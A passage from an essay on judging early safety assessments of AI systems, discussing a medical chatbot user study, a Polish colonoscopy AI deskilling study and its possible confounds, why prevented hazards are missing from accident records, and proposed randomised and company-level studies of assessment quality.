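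The three models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But the three already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they worked alone, so more knowledge would not solve the main problem. Better questions and clearer answers from the model might help, but their effect needs to be measured with people.

The participants in this study read invented cases and nobody was ill, so a developer could run a similar trial before launch. A team that relies on model scores or simulated users at that stage is choosing weaker evidence than it could get.

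### What happens after months of use

Some effects appear only after real users have worked with a system for some time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. The researchers compared the ones without AI to those from the three months before the centres introduced it.

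The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had become used to the AI's help and looked less carefully without it.

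The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Busier doctors may have been more tired. Doctors using AI also found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, which could also explain part of the fall in detection without AI.

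Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly deciding when each centre receives the AI. Centres still waiting would show how much detection rates change without it. Doctors would also need to do some examinations without AI throughout the study, on days chosen at random.

An early assessment can still list loss of skill as a risk, as the assessment of the sequencing assistant did. But nobody could have worked out from a design document whether the effect would be zero or six percentage points, or whether it would take three months or three years. The useful step at the design stage is to measure how well people perform before they start using the AI, because once they have used it for a year it is too late to measure that baseline.

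### What accident records leave out

These findings can make early assessment look worse than it is. Its main purpose is to improve the design, and a hazard that designers remove will never appear in an accident report. Suppose a system has 100 hazards. The analysts find 80 of them, and the designers remove 70 of those. Of the 30 that remain, the analysts had found 10. If all 30 are equally likely to cause an accident, someone judging by accident records would conclude that the analysts foresaw only a third of the hazards, although they found 80%.

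An analysis looks worse when designers act on it well, because the accidents they prevent never appear in accident records. This could also lower the figures from the Finnish plants, if some of the plants had carried out hazard analyses before the accidents. If MammoBot later works without injuring anyone, the changes in its requirements may be part of the reason, but no accident database will record that.

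Saying that designers had already removed the worst hazards is not enough to defend early assessment, because it would excuse any number of accidents. A defender could credit the analysis if there were few accidents, and still say that the worst had been prevented if there were many. This defense also leaves out the hazards that an assessment identifies but that were never real. Responding to one of these can use up money or add an alarm that distracts people from a more important one.

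Earlier researchers began to measure the quality of safety analyses. *Quality control in safety and risk analyses* (Suokas and Rouhiainen, 1989) proposed a checklist to use during each phase of an analysis. *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis* (Rouhiainen, 1993) judged four completed analyses in light of operating experience. Such checks can reveal a poor analysis, but to find out whether a good one makes systems safer, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

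A randomised study could provide that comparison. Researchers would give many design teams the same brief, for example an AI that recommends drug doses. Half the teams would carry out an early assessment, and the other half would spend the same number of hours improving the design in their usual way. Each team would then build a prototype. Evaluators who did not know which group each prototype came from would test it with real users and seeded errors, and count the serious hazards that remained.

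Suppose that prototypes without an early assessment have 10 serious hazards on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The study would then need about 28 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to an average of 7. Professional teams would be very expensive, so the first such study would probably use students. Students may find fewer hazards than professionals, and may also leave more for an assessment to find.

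A company could study its own projects more cheaply by keeping a dated copy of each early hazard list, recording which entries led to a design change, and comparing the list with every incident and near miss in the first two years of use. For each design change, engineers could restore the old version in a simulator and see whether the predicted harm occurs. The comparison could then count some correctly predicted hazards that the designers had removed. It would not detect hazards that nobody had predicted and that had not yet caused an incident, but it would show which kinds of problem the company's teams keep missing.
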